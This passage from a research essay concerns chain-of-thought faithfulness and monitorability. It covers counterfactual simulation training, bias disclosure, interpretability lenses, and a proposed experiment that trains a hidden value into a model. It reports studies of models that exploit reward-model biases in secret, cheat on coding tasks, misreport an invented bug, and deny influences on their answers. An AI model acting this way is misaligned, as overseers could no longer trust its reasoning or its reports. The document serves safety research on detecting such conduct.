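The predictor can be a person or a language model. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore treats this as a special case of faithfulness, in which a particular kind of reader must be able to use the explanation. An accurate explanation would score low if its readers couldn't apply it.

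Evidence is mixed on whether models' explanations help predict their behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help, though for Qwen3-32B the benefit shrank as the changed question differed from the original in more respects. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the explanations of two other Qwen models, using five predictors that ranged from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but misled the strong ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. That study looked at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, where a model may have less information on which to base an explanation than in a simple classification task.

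Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the test into a training method by rewarding a model for reasoning that lets a second model, the simulator, predict its answer to a changed prompt. In their main setting, the original prompt includes a cue such as a professor's opinion, and the changed prompt leaves it out. If the reasoning misleads the simulator, the model rewrites it to say that the cue influenced the answer, and training then favours the rewritten text over the original. The model can still follow the cue, since the reward depends only on whether the simulator can infer from the reasoning that it did.

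Hase and Potts score the simulator by combining two rates. Recall is the share of influenced answers that it identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly clears:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

A simulator that always named the cue as the cause would score 0. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. On one set of logic questions, recall for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. The improvement carried over to cues that weren't in the training.

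In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable to eat her husband's last donut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion, argued that the matter was minor and agreed with her, without acknowledging that her opinion had influenced its answer. After training, it argued that eating the donut was unacceptable, wrote that it would adjust its response to her perspective, and gave the same answer as before. The new text is much more useful to a reader, but training may have changed how the model reaches its answer as well as how it reports it. Deferring to the user is now a step in the argument, so her opinion may now affect the answer as a stated premise, whereas before it did so without being stated as one.

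The gains were also narrow. Another model's score rose from 34% to 72% for cues that recommended an option, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. Hase and Potts also tried generic changes, such as asking about a different substance or replacing "most" with "least". Training improved the simulator's accuracy on these by about 2 points, and on two of the four sets of questions the improvement came from more predictable answers rather than better reasoning text. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. The models seem to have learned to report recommendations in the prompt rather than everything that influences them.

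Simulation has a more basic limit, which depends on what the tester decides to change. Write the model's answer as *f*(*n*, *u*), where *n* stands for the factors its reasoning names and *u* for a factor it omits. If every changed prompt keeps the omitted factor at its original value, *u*₀, then the results depend only on

$$g(n) = f(n, u_0)$$

An explanation that describes *g* correctly will predict every answer and get a perfect score without mentioning *u*. In the traffic example, a reader could vary the cost of driving, the speed of the bus line and the traffic that a ring road attracts, while keeping the professor's remark in every version. She might learn how fast the bus line must be for the model to prefer it, but she would not learn that the model would already have preferred it without the remark.

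A tester whose predictions are poor could learn that the explanation is missing something, but not what. And if she uses the chain of thought to decide what to vary, she will vary only the factors stated in it. Hase and Potts avoid this problem in their cue-based tests because they planted the cue and so knew what to remove.

### What each test can find

The entries below show whether each test would detect a value's effect on the answer. In the first four columns, something in the prompt activates the value, such as the note about the bet. In the last column, the value is unstated and always active.

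| Test | Stated premise | Past the reasoning | Weight | Stopping | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Text intervention | Often | In part | No | Not in its usual form | Rarely |
| Information flow | In part | Yes | No | No | No |
| Counterfactual simulation | Yes | If the note changes | If the note changes | If the note changes | Sometimes |
| Disclosure of measured bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only against a neutral standard |
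| Internal probes | Adds little | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

The hint test compares a model's answers with and without a planted feature, so it can detect the feature's influence however it affects the answer. If the model's estimates change when a note about a bet is present, and its reasoning doesn't mention this effect, the model has left out a cause. The test doesn't show how the note changed the estimates.

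Disclosure of measured bias, the method Betley and colleagues use, has the same strength and the same weakness, but it handles chance differently. Instead of selecting runs that switched, it compares whole sets of answers. If a share *b* of answers falls on the good side without the note, and a share *p* with it, then the inferred share of biased runs is

$$p_{\text{biased}} = \frac{p - b}{1 - b}$$

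In the stopping example this is (0.875 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 75%. A classifier then sorts the transcripts by whether the model admits to a bias, mentions a possible bias, says nothing about it or denies it. Betley and colleagues match these transcripts to the biased runs in the order that most favours the model, starting with the admissions. Suppose that 875 of 1,000 answers are favourable, and that the model admits to a bias in 100 of those transcripts, mentions a possible one in 300, says nothing about it in 200 and denies it in 275. The first three groups cover only 600 of the 750 biased runs, so the model denies the bias in at least 150 biased runs.

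This minimum depends on what counts as a biased run. The formula assumes that some runs ignore the bet and the rest always end up on the good side. But under the stopping rule, all 1,000 runs follow the same policy, and the bet changes the side of only 375 answers, because 500 first estimates were favourable anyway. The admissions and mentions would cover all 375. Whether any denial must be false depends on what the model denied. "The bet didn't change my answer" could be true in a run where the first estimate was favourable, but "I am ignoring the bet" would be false even there, because the model would have tried again if the estimate had gone the other way.

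Text intervention works best on a stated premise. A researcher can delete or negate the line about helping the good cause and see whether the estimate falls. It may not, because the note is still in the prompt. For the direct route, she can rewrite the working so that it comes to 20 million. If the model still answers 32 million, something other than the working determines the answer, but the test doesn't identify that cause.

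When the value acts through weighting or stopping, the model passes tests that edit its stated reasoning. Changing the spot count or deleting the final attempt changes the estimate, as researchers expect when the reasoning determines the answer. To test for the stopping rule, a researcher could insert a finished estimate, sometimes just above 30 million and sometimes just below, and count how often the model starts again. If it starts again more often after estimates unfavourable to the good cause, and the pattern reverses when the causes swap sides, then the good cause is affecting when the model stops.

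Information-flow measures work best for the direct route, because they are designed to detect influence that bypasses the text. They can undervalue an honest premise that repeats something in the prompt. They miss weighting and stopping, just as they missed a professor's remark that biased the argument, because the influence passes through the text. The bet determines the 270, which then determines the answer.

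Counterfactual simulation can reveal all three unstated routes, but only if a changed prompt removes the note or swaps the causes. A reader who has seen no sign of the influence will expect the same estimate as before, and her errors show that the explanation was incomplete. With the stopping route, a sharp reader might notice that the model stopped just after passing 30 million and predict the new answer correctly. The reasoning would then score well even though the model never stated its reason, because simulation measures what a reader can infer from the text.

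When the model decides whether to try again, a probe might read from its activations whether the current estimate helps the good cause. That would suggest that the model uses this information, but to show that it does, a researcher has to change the information inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

### A value that nothing in the prompt switches on

Many values have no matching feature in the prompt that testers can add or remove, as they can with the note about the bet. Suppose training has left a model with a strong preference for quick results over fairness. That preference affects its answers to the traffic question, whether or not the prompt mentions the professor, and to other policy questions. Comparing the two traffic answers therefore doesn't reveal it. Betley and colleagues suspect that models' values also bias answers where testers have no such feature to vary,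 for example when a user asks directly for advice on investing in AI companies.

Information-flow measures cannot detect a preference stored in the weights, because the preference is the same in every run and a constant carries no information about which answer a particular prompt will get. Text intervention might show that the model's answer doesn't depend on its stated argument, but it will miss a value that affects how the model weighs the reasons it states.

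One remedy is to vary the options the value applies to, since nobody can vary the value itself. A researcher could offer the model a series of road charges, with larger and larger rebates for poorer drivers but longer and longer delays before they start, to see how much delay it accepts for a given gain in fairness. With enough choices, she could estimate the rate at which it trades one for the other. The table has "sometimes" for counterfactual simulation because a reader misled about the trade-off will make wrong predictions about such cases. But the rate alone doesn't show that the model is biased, because people also disagree about how much delay fairness is worth.

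A researcher needs a neutral standard to call a pattern in a model's decisions a bias. On questions with known answers, she can use the truth. Otherwise she might compare two versions of a model, but this reveals only their differences. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) compares two models built on the same base. Both favoured job applicants from ethnic minorities, and the one with more training in reasoning also favoured women. Someone who only compared the two models' decisions would notice the second bias and might miss the first. The paper also suggests that such biases may be harder for a model to mention than planted cues, because a cue is an explicit item in the prompt. If so, a model that usually discloses the cues in hint tests may disclose values it acquired in training less often.

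Another option is to ask the model about its values in general and compare the reply with its choices. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many failures are difficult or impossible to detect in a single response and appear only across related ones. They propose scoring a model's descriptions of its own behaviour against that behaviour on a set of prompts. If the model says that it cares equally about speed and fairness, but gives up a lot of fairness for a slightly earlier start, its description is wrong. This test needs no switch in the prompt, but it does need a set of choices in which the two values conflict. It also doesn't show which of the model's past answers would have been different.

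### Detecting an influence that the model doesn't report

Monitorability is whether a reader can detect a property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. It differs from faithfulness because a reader can sometimes detect an influence that the model leaves out or denies. In the transcript where Claude moves from 54 million to 36 million, it misreports the causes of its output, but its repeated references to the threshold could still make a careful reader suspicious.

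A model can also be hard to monitor even when its report is accurate. It might correctly state every cause of its answer but take ten thousand lines to do so, or use terms that the reader can't assess. Young describes earlier work in which models seemed faithful but were hard to monitor because they left out key factors. If faithfulness requires a complete report, those models weren't faithful either.

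The G-mean that Hase and Potts use measures monitorability, since it is higher when the reasoning lets a monitor separate influenced answers from uninfluenced ones. Betley and colleagues tested whether a monitor could tell from the text that the bet had influenced the answer. Claude models were generally the hardest to monitor, probably because they discuss the bet whether or not it affects the answer, which raises suspicion about every run equally.

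Each unstated route leaves different evidence for a monitor. The direct route can leave a mismatch between the working and the answer. Selective stopping shows up across many transcripts, as the model keeps revising unfavourable estimates and accepts favourable ones. Weighting is probably the hardest to detect, because 270 spots is a reasonable figure and the model can argue reasonably for it. A monitor would have to read many runs with the causes on each side before noticing that the reasonable figures always lean the same way.

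### Values that a model could put into words

The text isn't the only place to look for a trace. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied which of a model's internal representations it is ready to express, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a simple question: if the activation at some point in the network changed slightly, how would that change what the model says, now or later? They average the effect over a thousand prompts:

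$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer activation at the same or a later token. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and converting the result into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary gives a ranked list of the words that the activation disposes the model to say. Gurnee and colleagues call the representations behind these words verbalizable. These representations account for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations.

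A model can use information that isn't verbalizable in this sense. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters in each line. It broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers replaced any representation of a number in the forties with one in the sixties, the line breaks didn't move. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65.

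A value could work like the line length, influencing every paragraph without being in a form that the model would report, so an empty readout doesn't show that a value is inactive. The model might still be able to report the value when asked, because the question brings the information into a reportable form, much as the teacher who gives shy pupils more time recognizes the habit only when someone points it out.

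A word's appearance in the lens readout doesn't show that the model is using it. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readout during every task. Replacing its representation with that of "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author who wrote in that language, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Only the intervention showed which tasks depended on the word.

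Some representations could be put into words but aren't. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices, and then made it begin a reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases, and never for the one it had originally chosen. A preference was evidently present but missing from the text. It wasn't a reason for the answer, though, because the researchers had fixed the answer.

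In one model, the lens detected a hidden aim that no feature of the prompt had to activate, which makes this the most relevant result for values that are always active. Earlier researchers had trained the model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to exploit those biases without telling users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of the model's responses, even when the question was simple arithmetic such as 17 times 23. They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim.

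That model had learned its aim partly through words, which may explain why words related to the aim could be found. Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Terms such as "fake" and "secretly" were already common in the lens's output after the model was trained on documents describing the cheating, and reinforcement learning then strengthened them. A preference learned only from rewards might produce a weaker signal, and researchers who didn't know the preference wouldn't know which words to look for.

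Gurnee and colleagues also showed that a value can affect behaviour through verbalizable representations without appearing in the text. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a short ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted a task and asked for one. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to summarize its progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 0 means openly admitting the fabrication and 1 means presenting the bug as real. When the researchers removed the representations of 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. The same removal made no difference to the original model. On a second test of honesty, removing the representations of such words reversed only part of the improvement.

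This is better evidence than a probe can give, because removing the representations changed the behaviour. But the lens identifies only single words or fragments, so it can miss a value that takes a phrase to express. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that behaviour which training has made automatic might bypass these representations, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring. The lens may therefore be least able to find the most habitual values.

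### Training a value of known strength into a model

The verdicts in the table rest mostly on argument, but an experiment could check them. In the experiment proposed below, researchers would train a value of known strength into a model, make sure the model doesn't state it, and run every test on that model.

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement can't supply the right answers for such a comparison. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) evaluates faithfulness measures against people's labels, but a person reading a sensible argument for 270 spots couldn't tell that a bet had influenced it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* acknowledges that it did not include controlled experiments with biased training data.

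Two studies resemble the experiment proposed here. According to Hase and Potts, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to report the preferences that describe their choices across many cases, such as choices between imaginary apartments. Gurnee and colleagues used honesty training to install a value and traced it inside the model. The proposed experiment would add a comparison between tests, in the following steps.

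1. The researchers write several thousand policy questions. Each has two options, with stated scores for cost, fairness and speed.
2. They train copies of one model to choose as if speed had an extra weight, λ. If *d* is the first option's overall advantage when all factors count equally, and *s* is its advantage in speed, the copy should choose it with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d + \lambda s)}}$$

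3. They prepare different training texts for the four routes. Some state the priority on speed. Others pair the original model's arguments with the shifted choices, argue from true premises but lean towards speed, or reopen the comparison only when the slower option is ahead.
4. In half the copies, the extra weight applies only when the prompt contains a particular phrase. In the other half it always applies.
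5. They measure λ from each copy's choices on new questions, since training may not produce the strength they intended.
6. Other researchers run all six tests without knowing which copy is which.

Suppose the first option is faster by 1 point, but the second makes up for this on cost and fairness, so that *d* is 0. The copies should then choose the faster option 50% of the time when λ = 0, 73% when λ = 1, and 88% when λ = 2. The researchers therefore know how strongly the unstated value influences each copy. A test detects that value if its result changes steadily as λ rises, and researchers can measure the test's false positive rate on the copies with λ = 0. If the table is right, information-flow scores should worsen as λ rises in the copies that bypass their reasoning and stay flat in those that only weight it differently. If the scores also worsen in the weighting copies, the table is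 wrong about them.

The training texts might not produce the intended routes, because a copy could learn both to slant its arguments and to bypass them. Using one of the six tests to confirm the route would be circular, so the researchers would need separate evidence, such as the effect of changing the model's internal representation of speed at different points in its reasoning.

Training on written arguments could also make the value easier to put into words than one acquired in the ordinary way. Some copies should therefore learn from choices alone, with no reasoning text. If such a copy later writes balanced arguments but still picks the faster of two evenly matched options 88% of the time, its priority on speed is a measurable cause that the researchers trained into it and that never appears in its reasoning.
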